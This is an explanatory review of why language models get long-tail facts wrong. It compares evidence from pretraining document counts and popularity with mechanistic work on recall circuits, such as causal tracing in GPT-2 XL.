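# Pretraining frequency and factual-recall circuits as explanations of long-tail knowledge failures in language models

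## What are long-tail knowledge failures, and what two explanations are offered for them?

A long-tail knowledge failure is a language model's wrong answer to a question about a fact that few of its training documents state. Large models almost always give the right date for Albert Einstein's birthday, which is well documented. By contrast, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with some 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

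*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) lists several such mistakes by GPT-3. The paper introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on entities ranging from famous to obscure. GPT-3 named Sachin Kundalkar as the director of *The White Suit*, a film by Lazar Ristovski, and Florenz Ziegfeld as the producer of *The Cocoanuts*, which Walter Wanger produced. Both answers are fluent and correctly give a person's name. A reader can't tell from them whether the model had stored the right name and failed to produce it, or had never stored it.

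Some researchers study these errors by counting how often the relevant names appear together in the training text, and others by tracing how the trained network arrives at an answer.

### Facts, questions and the tail

The usual test is closed-book question answering, in which the model has to answer from its parameters, the numbers set by training, without documents or a search engine. Apart from lucky guesses, its correct answers come mainly from its pretraining corpus, the very large body of text on which it first learned to predict the next word.

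The facts in these tests typically have a subject, a relation and an object, as in Dante (subject), born in (relation), Florence (object). The question gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. PopQA takes such triples from Wikidata, a public database, and puts each subject into a template for one of 16 relations, such as "Who was the director of …?". Subjects and many objects are entities, meaning particular people, places, works or organisations, regardless of which name is used, so "Florence" and "City of Florence" count as one entity. Some facts don't fit this form neatly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses facts from running Wikipedia text, where one sentence may connect two entities by several relations at once.

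If facts are ranked by how often web text mentions them, the frequency drops steeply, roughly as a power law, from a few facts that appear very often to a long "tail" of facts that hardly appear at all. In a random sample of entities in *Beyond Questions* (2026), 62% had fewer than 20 statements on Wikidata and only the top 5% had 50 or more. London and Google are at the head of the distribution. *TailNLG* (2026) gives the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel as an example from the tail.

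The field has no single agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) observe in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. *RPDR* (2026) classes a question as long-tail when its subject's frequency falls below a chosen threshold. *TailNLG* sets the cutoff at a certain number of Wikidata claims. Both rules classify entities rather than facts, which is convenient but slightly imprecise, since there are plenty of obscure facts about famous people.

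A closer measure is the co-occurrence count, the number of training documents that contain both the subject and the object. For the question about Dante's birthplace, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This requires access to the training corpus, which is closed for GPT-3 and most commercial models. Researchers then use popularity instead, such as the monthly Wikipedia page views used for PopQA. Popularity is only a proxy, and its effect may vary by model. *Beyond Questions* reports that the effect differed among GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout.

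### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all research on recall concerns the decoder-only transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the standard architecture behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, with the caveat that OpenAI has not disclosed how its recent models are built.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words often survive whole, while an unusual name tends to break up, so that "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. From here on every position in the text has its own vector, the hidden state, and a stack of layers revises it one after another. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, has 28. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in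 *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the revision as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the layer's attention sublayer contributes, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what its MLP sublayer contributes. Each layer adds to a running sum and never replaces it wholesale. Researchers also call this sum the residual stream.

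Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a single head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the state at position $i$. The weight $a_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ draws from position $j$, and the learned matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies across. The condition $j \le i$ means that heads can only look backwards. In "Pietro Mennea", therefore, the token "nea" is the first position from which the whole name is in view, and work on factual recall pays special attention to the last token of the subject for this reason.

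An MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the output back to the state. Ferrando and colleagues describe a widely used interpretation of these steps as a kind of memory. The first matrix holds keys, which respond to patterns in the state. The second holds values, and the sublayer adds each value in proportion to how strongly its key responds. Under this interpretation, a key that responds to the end of a particular person's name could cause the sublayer to add information about that person.

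After the last layer, the output layer turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model has recalled the fact if "Apple" has the highest probability. Some token always ranks highest, even if the network has stored nothing about the subject, which is partly why failures are so often wrong but plausible names.

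### A count and a circuit

The data explanation starts from the finding that models answer more accurately when more training documents contain both the subject and the object of a fact. For BLOOM-176B, a large open model, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of such documents increased from ten to ten thousand. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a strong relation between frequency and accuracy across languages and training checkpoints of the open model OLMo. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model without the relevant documents for a set of questions, and accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many of them. This suggests that the relation is causal, and doesn't arise only because obscure questions are harder.

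Kalai and colleagues push the data explanation to its limit, with an argument that never refers to the network at all. They consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand of them is no help with the next. Let the singleton rate, $sr$, be the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer in the training data, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. Any learning algorithm will then, with probability of at least 99%, produce a model whose error rate satisfies

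$$err \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

$E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to prompt $c$. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second correction shrinks as the data grow. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is roughly the mismatch between the probability the model gives to its more likely outputs and the probability those outputs have in the data. The authors argue that ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If a fifth of birthday facts appear once in the corpus, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

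The theorem gives a lower bound on the average error rate. It applies to models fresh from pretraining, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid the bound but would no longer be calibrated. The theorem also does not identify which birthdays the model will get wrong, or explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered 15 June on one attempt and 1 January on another.

The mechanistic explanation starts with how a trained network processes a single question. It centers on the recall circuit, the set of layers, token positions and components that carry a fact from the subject's name to the predicted answer. Researchers find this circuit by intervening in the computation. One widely used method, causal tracing, corrupts the subject's input and restores internal states one at a time to see which of them bring back the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025)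 calls this method a central framework for interpretability. Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions and inferred that recall has three steps. Early MLP sublayers add attributes of the subject to the representation at its last token, information about the relation moves to the final position, and attention heads in later layers then move the requested attribute there.

Geva and colleagues looked only at queries that the model had answered correctly, so their circuit describes how recall succeeds. Explaining a failure with it requires a further claim about where the computation departed from this circuit, and that claim needs its own evidence.

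The frequency and circuit explanations can both be true of the same error, because frequency describes the training data and a circuit describes the computation in the trained network. The first gives the error's cause in training, and the second gives its mechanism when the model answers. The model might get Kalai's birthday wrong because the corpus mentions the date once or never, and also because nothing resembling a date reached the last token of "Kalai" for later attention heads to find. The frequency explanation predicts what would have happened with more documents in the corpus, while the circuit explanation predicts what would happen if someone altered a hidden state in the middle of the computation. The remedies differ too. Calderon and colleagues point out that a fact the model never stored calls for changes to pretraining, such as wider data or a larger network, whereas a fact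 it stored but cannot reach calls for later training or more computation when the question is asked.

The two explanations can both be true, but that doesn't settle how closely they are connected. A fact's rarity in the pretraining data might always disrupt recall at the same place in the network, or the place might vary from case to case.

### Three possible relations between them

One possibility is that low frequency produces a single characteristic breakdown in the circuit. A recent proposal shows what this could look like. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Across the 16 models for which they fitted their main equation, two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality: the model's parameter count $P$ and the number $S$ of scholarly works on the topic.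 The equation is

$$quality = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

with $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The authors suggest that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so that the concepts interfere with one another. A fact comes back when its signal, which grows with frequency, rises above a noise floor that falls as the network gets bigger. If they are right, obscure facts share one fault: they are too faint. But Smith and colleagues never look inside a model, and they themselves describe the data as consistent with this form and not as singling it out. Their $S$ is also a property of whole topics, and it mixes how often text repeats a fact with how many facts there are to know.

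Evidence that a single breakdown causes long-tail errors would have to come from inside the network. When a model gets a rare fact wrong, recall should fail at the same step across relations and models, and the failure should be more severe the less often the fact appears in the pretraining data. Repairing that step should restore the right answer. The same failure should also be rare among errors on well-documented facts, since otherwise it would be a feature of errors in general.

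Alternatively, low frequency may produce several different breakdowns. Badhe and colleagues describe the loss of rare knowledge as a "compound failure" that cascades through the whole pipeline. In pretraining, rare facts contribute few and noisy updates. Rare names break into many tokens, and their representations suffer interference from those of more common names. Later training can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions, and the procedure that picks the output words may discard a correct but improbable token. This account classifies other people's findings, not all of which concern the recall circuit. Calderon and colleagues give an example of two failures that an accuracy score doesn't distinguish. A model that cannot name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may never have stored the fact, or it may be able to say where Oasis first played but fail when the question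 is reversed.

This view would be more likely if errors on rarely seen facts fell into distinct groups, each with its own internal signature and its own effective fix. The groups should persist among facts with the same count. If they appear only when comparing facts seen twice with facts seen fifty times, they may be milder and more severe forms of one fault.

The remaining possibility is that counts and circuits explain only some of the same errors, so some errors would have a circuit explanation but no low count. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a question in which a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given that the musician is associated with Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the act All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model picks him anyway. Both musicians are well known. The researchers suspect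 that the model associates the record label with Clapton so strongly that the association overrides the clue. Someone who favours counting could fairly reply that frequency still explains the error, through the high frequency of the wrong association rather than the low frequency of the right one.

Other errors would involve a low count but no failure in the recall circuit. If the corpus never gave Kalai's birthday, every component might work as it does for Einstein's but have no stored date to retrieve. Such cases are hard to identify because the right answer is missing at the subject's last token whether the network never stored it or failed to retrieve it. Low counts also don't always lead to errors. On PopQA's questions about which country a place is in, accuracy was high and showed no trend with popularity, probably because the places' names suggest the answer. Relying on the name also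 led GPT-3 to put Pierre, the city in South Dakota, in France.

Partial overlap would gain support if a sizeable share of errors on frequent facts came from a fault that researchers can locate and repair, and if interventions on the circuit recovered nothing for a sizeable share of errors on rare facts. It is compatible with either of the other views, because those concern only rare facts. For example, a model could have one characteristic fault for rare facts and separate problems with frequent ones.

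Testing these explanations properly requires a model whose training text and internal states can both be inspected, such as GPT-J. Kandpal and colleagues counted entities in the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus, and included GPT-J among the models they tested. In a separate study on a different question, Geva and colleagues traced GPT-J's recall of facts layer by layer.

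## How closely does accuracy follow the number of training documents about a fact?

Accuracy rises with the co-occurrence count in several families of models and with several ways of counting. The curve is least informative at its lower end, where the long-tail facts are, because counting errors matter most there and the models get most of the questions wrong.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

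To find the documents about a fact such as Dante's birthplace, Kandpal and colleagues began by running an entity-linking program, DBpedia Spotlight, on every document. It attached a unique identifier to each name it recognised, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" received the same one. For each entity, the researchers then stored the list of documents in which it appears. They did this for five corpora, including the Pile, on which GPT-J and the GPT-Neo models were trained, and the English part of ROOTS, the training corpus of BLOOM. Processing the 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

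Next, they reduced each test question to a pair of entities, one from the question and one from the answer. The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. The answer entity is the one that occurs most often in the question's list of accepted answers. If the question contains several entities, the program keeps the one that shares the most documents with the answer entity. It then counts the documents that appear in both entities' lists.

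Take an invented corpus of five documents:

| Document | Text | Entities the program links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dante was born in Florence in about 1265. | Dante, Florence |
| 2 | Florence banished Dante in 1302. | Dante, Florence |
| 3 | My cousin Dante flew to Florence last week. | Dante (wrongly), Florence |
| 4 | The author of the *Inferno* was born in the city on the Arno. | *Inferno*, Arno |
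| 5 | Florence and Siena are both in Tuscany. | Florence, Siena, Tuscany |

The question is "In what city was the poet Dante born?", and the accepted answers are "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy". Two of these refer to Florence, so Florence is the answer entity and Dante is the question entity. Dante's list contains documents 1, 2 and 3, and Florence's contains documents 1, 2, 3 and 5. The count is the number of documents on both lists, which is 3. But only document 1 states where Dante was born. Document 2 is about his exile, and document 3 is about somebody else. Document 4 also gives his birthplace, but the program doesn't count it because it contains neither name.

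Errors like these are common. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 TriviaQA questions and read one randomly chosen document from those counted for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% were partly relevant, and 40% had no bearing on it. For example, one question asks which New York building by a certain architect was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A document that names the architect of the Chrysler Building but leaves out the record would count as partly relevant.

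On these figures, a count of ten corresponds on average to three or four documents that state the fact, and a count of one often corresponds to none. If the error rate is similar for rare and common facts, it shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its shape, but the sample of 300 doesn't show whether the rate is similar. The researchers also discarded every question with a count of zero because they thought a zero was probably a linking error. Their curves start at a count of one, so they can't show how a model does on a fact that its corpus never mentions.

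### The curve and its rivals

Kandpal and colleagues gave each model four sample questions with answers, followed by the test question, and counted a response as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer. They grouped the questions by number of relevant documents on a logarithmic scale (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and averaged the accuracy in each group. The rise in BLOOM-176B's accuracy from 25% to above 55% was measured on TriviaQA. The GPT-Neo models show the same pattern, and it also appears on Natural Questions, where BLOOM's accuracy is lower overall. Accuracy also depended on model size, with BLOOM-176B over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents.

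To test whether a single entity's fame could explain accuracy, the researchers counted only the documents with the question entity, or only those with the answer entity. Both counts correlated with accuracy across the whole set of questions, but neither did among questions where the pair appeared together in fewer than five documents. Dante's fame, for example, apparently doesn't help a model with a fact that hardly any document connects to him. The test is a little weaker than it looks, because accuracy is low throughout this group, which leaves little variation for any count to predict.

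Questions about obscure things are not confusing or badly worded, so poor wording doesn't explain why models answer them less accurately. Five people separately answered each question in a subset of Natural Questions, and the researchers scored each person against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. But they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores don't show that the answers would be equally easy to remember.

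The comparison with humans is closer when the model is given the text. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied GPT-Neo models with a 300-word passage containing the answer, accuracy rose most on the rare questions, and the models' curve then resembled the human one. However, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, ran a similar test on nanochat, a family of small open models, and found that accuracy was still higher for frequent answers, although it depended less on frequency than it did without a passage. The two results may not conflict, because the nanochat models had at most 2.2 billion parameters and their passages were 200-word extracts from web pages. Whether rare questions are as easy as others once the text is available seems to depend on the text and the reader.

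*NanoKnow* also counts documents more strictly. For each question, a keyword search retrieves up to 100 candidate documents from nanochat's training corpus. A program keeps those that contain the answer string, and a separate language model, Qwen3-8B, checks whether the text around the match actually answers the question. This excludes, for example, a page that mentions the singer Rihanna without revealing whom Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about. For the models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters, accuracy still more than doubled between answers with 1 to 5 verified documents and answers with 51 or more, so loose counting doesn't explain the upward curve.

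Gu and colleagues kept the questions for which they found no supporting document, which the earlier results had left out. One 1.9-billion-parameter model answered 0.8% of these correctly on Natural Questions, compared with 19.6% of the questions that had support. On SQuAD, a set of questions written from Wikipedia passages, the figures were 1.5% and 11.4%. The 561-million-parameter models answered almost nothing correctly at any frequency, and the researchers suggest that models this small lack the capacity to memorise. Because of the limit of 100 candidates, the counts can't distinguish an answer with 100 supporting documents from one with 10,000. Most of the range over which BLOOM improved lies above that limit.

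### Taking the documents away

These results are only correlational, so Kandpal and colleagues ran their retraining test. They first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model for a single pass through all of C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of filtered web pages. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each bin and deleted every document that counted as relevant to any of them, which removed about 30% of C4. They trained a second version of the model on the remaining documents, also for a single pass.

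The second model's accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions that had had few. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The researchers addressed this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training affects those questions too. Questions whose documents had stayed in the corpus would have been a better check. Even so, a slight general loss is unlikely to account for a large drop on the frequent facts.

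The small difference on rare facts is harder to interpret. The first model already got most of them wrong, so deleting their documents could not lower accuracy much (a floor effect). The causal evidence therefore comes mainly from frequent facts. For rare facts, the result would look much the same whether a handful of documents had no effect or helped with a few facts, because a loss of five correct answers in a bin of 100 questions is hard to distinguish from chance.

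The experiment also compares only all of the relevant documents with none of them, so it doesn't show what happens when a fact goes from ten documents to a hundred, the change the curve describes. The deleted documents contained more than the fact being tested. Removing every page that mentions both Dante and Florence also removes much of what the corpus contains about his exile and his poetry, so the second model may have learned less about Dante in general. Adding documents about rare facts would test the tail more directly.

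### Popularity when the corpus is closed

*When Not to Trust Language Models* gives two reasons besides closed corpora for using Wikipedia page views as the measure of popularity in PopQA. First, linking entities across billions of tokens takes a lot of computation and produces noisy counts. Second, counting how often a subject and answer appear together requires knowing the answer, while the subject's popularity can be looked up from the question alone. A system can therefore use popularity to decide in advance whether to trust the model or look the answer up. With a popularity threshold tuned for each relation, such a system using GPT-3 reached 46.5% accuracy on PopQA, 5.3 points above the best setup without a threshold.

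Popularity may work as an estimate of how many training documents cover a fact, because different corpora cover much the same things. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents, the rankings from any two of the five corpora correlated at between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one large web corpus is usually rare in the others, so popularity should also be a useful estimate for corpora that companies keep private.

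In the ten models tested on PopQA, accuracy rose with popularity for almost every relation. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether the model answered correctly ranged from about 0.1 in the smallest GPT-Neo model to about 0.4 in the largest GPT-3 model. It was often weakest for relations where the answer is easy to guess. For colours, models tend to answer "red" whatever the object, which is correct often enough to earn a good score even on objects whose colour they haven't learned. Occupations, authors and directors are harder to guess, and larger models often showed a strong correlation for these relations. Some correct answers about obscure subjects are therefore probably guesses, which makes accuracy rise less steeply with popularity than it would if only stored facts counted.

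### Better counts on a smaller corpus

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) avoided the choice between noisy counts and page views by training their own models on text that they could annotate thoroughly. They trained twelve models, with between 170 million and 1 billion parameters, on the 3.6 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The annotations come from the hyperlinks that Wikipedia's editors added, from an entity linker, and from a program for coreference resolution, which connects expressions such as "he" or "the team" with the name they stand for. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, the annotations distinguish "Buffalo" meaning the Buffalo Bills from "Buffalo" meaning the city, and they also assign "the team" to the Bills.

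To check the result, Gottesman and colleagues retrieved passages about 1,000 entities and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each passage mentioned the entity. At least 97% did, however many passages they retrieved. That share fell to 84% when they searched for an entity's exact name instead, and to as low as 27% when they added nicknames and ignored capital letters. They also inspected 112 mentions by hand and found three errors, one of which linked an Australian outlaw's name to a science-fiction story.

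These figures measure whether a passage mentions the right entity, not whether it states the fact, so they aren't comparable with the 33% that Kandpal and colleagues found. For example, a passage can mention both Dante and Florence but be about his exile rather than his birth there.

With these annotations, the researchers found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA better than page views did, and better than the number of passages mentioning either entity alone. The same was true of three other open models of similar size, although they had trained on far more than Wikipedia. Page views are therefore a workable substitute when the pair count is unavailable. The models correctly answered up to 66% of questions about frequent pairs but only 7.4% of PopQA as a whole, which consists mostly of questions about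 rare facts.

The researchers also tracked facts across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Every 20,000 steps, they tested a 1-billion-parameter model and recorded which facts it had learned or forgotten and how often each had appeared since the previous test. The model learned frequent facts more readily, but it also forgot them more often. Summed over the intervals, it forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than a thousand times and learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. Some of this forgetting is expected, because the model knew more of the frequent facts and so had more of them to forget, but even a thousand appearances didn't guarantee that it would retain a fact.

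The stage of training also made a difference, which a total for the whole corpus doesn't show. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, although by then each step changed its parameters the least. For facts about which country something is in, the largest share came between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and for facts about people's religion, between steps 60,000 and 80,000.

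Accuracy also correlates with how the documents refer to the entities. Among facts with more than ten appearances, those the model answered correctly had a slightly higher share of training steps in which both entities appeared under their explicit names, such as "Donald Trump" rather than "he" or "the 47th president". The difference was larger for facts with more than a thousand appearances. To test whether explicit names cause the higher accuracy, Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing the indirect mentions with names and retraining. Differences in naming can't explain failures in the tail, because facts with ten or fewer appearances always had explicit names, whether the model got them right or wrong.

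### Adding the size of the model

Counts alone leave out the size of the model, which the S-shaped equation of Smith and colleagues includes. With the values they fitted, it reads

$$quality = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

with $P$ in billions of parameters. Quality runs from 0 to 1 and combines whether a reference is real, and correct in its details, with whether it is relevant. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the equation gives about 0.58 for climate change, with some 1.2 million works, and about 0.15 for the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Because the coefficient for size is about three times that for frequency, doubling the model roughly makes up for a topic that is ten times rarer.

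Model size alone accounted for 42% of the variation, and topic frequency added another 18 percentage points. Within each of four model families, size accounted for 74% to 94% of the variation in average quality, although two families had only three data points. Much of the remaining variation comes from how companies train their models. Models with the same number of parameters differed in quality by up to 0.23.

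Comparing papers within a topic comes closer to testing single facts. Frequently cited papers presumably appear more often in training text, so small models should recall mainly those, while larger models should also recall less famous ones. Smith and colleagues found this pattern. The real papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model listed had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models hardly recalled anything. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave nine references in political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with a different year each time.

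Quality rose with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models. The exception was Grok 3, where the correlation was slightly negative. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the correlation was close to zero. Smith and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek result to a ceiling effect, because nearly all of the model's references were correct. This explanation is only partly convincing, since the model scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. The Qwen3 family improved unusually fast with size, probably because its smallest model was so poor that any larger one would have looked much better.

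The frequency measure is also indirect, since the researchers had no access to the training text of any of the 38 models. They note that better-trained models may also be larger, and that only controlled training runs could separate the effects of size and data. A service that Smith co-founded checked the references. It agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of ratings and never rated an invented reference as real.

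### What became of the quadrillion-parameter estimate

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. They plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line ($R^2$ = 0.98). If that line continued, a model would need over $10^{18}$ parameters to match the accuracy of humans or of a strong system trained for the task. Their introduction gives a smaller number as an example, one quadrillion ($10^{15}$), which became the better-known figure.

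Other results at the time showed even less benefit from size. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 16%, and the largest GPT-3 scored 19%. In Wikipedia-trained models of up to 1 billion parameters, Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with pairs that appeared together in at least 100 passages but had little effect below that. Part of the disagreement probably arises because the questions in Natural Questions tend to be about popular subjects, so even its rarer facts may concern things that appeared often in other contexts during training.

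No one has trained a model nearly large enough to test the estimate directly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 600 times smaller than a quadrillion parameters. But the trend behind the estimate has held over a much wider range of sizes than BLOOM covered. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of size ($R^2$ = 0.91). At the far end of the tail, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters still couldn't reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

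Li also checked whether better training had made model size less important. There is good evidence that it has for reasoning, where a small recent model can match a much larger old one. Li found no clear evidence of this for facts. Across 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li's explanation is that a model can work out a conclusion from general skills but has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a contest began, which takes up space.

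The true fit is probably looser than 0.91 because of one of Li's filters. To weed out ambiguous questions, Li dropped any that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This also removed questions on which size didn't help. But the filter can hardly have produced a trend across 93 models from 19 companies.

The trend has held up better than the quadrillion-parameter estimate extrapolated from it. Li expects accuracy within any one tier of obscurity to follow an S-curve as models grow, rising slowly at first and then steeply. On this account, the average over seven tiers looks straight only because their curves start to rise at different model sizes. If Li is right, a line fitted to rare facts alone, while BLOOM was still on the shallow part of the curve, would greatly overestimate the size needed. The equation of Smith and colleagues, which is also S-shaped,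 supports this. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, which is some 30 times the size of the largest model they tested but only a twentieth of a quadrillion. This estimate is better grounds for doubting the older figure than for replacing it, because listing references is a different task from answering trivia and the researchers caution that the real requirement is probably higher.

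All of these estimates treat a wrong answer as a sign that the model lacks the fact. Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models of 2025 and 2026 encode a high proportion of facts, which would mean that model size does not explain many of the remaining errors.

### Averages and single errors

BLOOM-176B correctly answered about a quarter of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten documents counted as relevant. This average could mean that it had a one-in-four chance of answering each question correctly, or that it had reliably stored a quarter of the answers and none of the rest. The corpus may also have lacked the answers to some of these questions, since many of the counted documents are irrelevant.

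Page views don't predict the answers to individual questions any more precisely. A correlation of 0.4 between popularity and correctness can produce a clear trend across thousands of questions, but it leaves most of the variation between questions unexplained. Accuracy on a single fact can also change during training, even though the number of documents about it in the corpus is fixed. Gottesman and colleagues compared six checkpoints from the same training run and found facts that the model got right, then wrong, then right again.

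BLOOM still got over 40% of questions wrong when ten thousand documents mentioned both entities. A low document count can't explain those errors, and some may come from a stronger association with another answer.

The smooth rise in between doesn't show how many kinds of error there are. A model may fail to store a fact, or store it but fail to recall it. If both errors become less common as the number of documents grows, accuracy will rise in the same way whatever their proportions.

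## What happens inside a language model when it recalls a fact correctly?

In the recall circuit, MLPs add attributes at the subject's last token, and later attention heads move the requested attribute to the final position. Researchers pieced this account together from several experiments that measure different things, and it fits some families of models better than others.

### Damaging the subject and repairing one state

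*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs each prompt through the model three times. For example, the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" should continue with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle", which obscures the subject and makes "Seattle" less likely. The third run starts with the same noise, but the researchers replace the corrupted state at one token and one layer with the saved one and let the rest of the computation continue. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information that the answer depends on.

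Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,x_i^{\ell}}[o]$ its probability after the researchers restore the state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored state are

$$TE = P[o] - P_*[o] \qquad\qquad IE = P_{*,\,x_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes "Dante Alighieri was born in the city of" with "Florence" at a probability of 0.60, and that adding noise to the name reduces this to 0.10. The total effect is then 0.50. If restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of "Alighieri" raises the probability to 0.40, that state's indirect effect is 0.30, or 60% of the total effect. If restoring the same layer at "born" raises it only to 0.12, the indirect effect there is 0.02. The states' indirect effects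 don't have to add up to the total effect, because their information overlaps. Layer 16 contains most of what was in layer 15, so restoring either one might give the same 0.30.

The noise has to be strong for this to work. Meng and colleagues made it three times the normal spread of the token vectors and repeated each prompt ten times with fresh noise. With noise equal to that spread, the answer's probability hardly changed, so there was little to restore. Other kinds of strong noise gave a similar pattern.

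### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% in the clean run to 8.5% in the corrupted run, a difference they report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Even when the model completed a fact correctly, it often gave the answer only a modest probability.

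Two groups of states had a large effect. The first, at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, was inevitable because the model computes its prediction from the final state there, so restoring that state restores the answer completely. The second, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, was one nobody had reported before. Its effect was largest at layer 15, where restoring a single state recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

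The researchers then restored only the outputs of the MLP or attention sublayers. Restoring a single sublayer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring its outputs around layer 32 raised the probability by about 8 points, to 16.5%. Because each figure covers ten layers, the results identify a region of the network, not a particular layer that holds the fact.

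A further test supports the role of the MLPs. The researchers restored a state at the subject's last token but kept that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, while restoring one in a higher layer kept most of its effect. Freezing the attention outputs instead had no comparable effect. This is what we'd expect if the lowest layers contain little more than the subject's identity and the middle MLPs turn that identity into information about the subject.

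Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes in a representation of the subject and adds memorised properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that the model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle MLPs.

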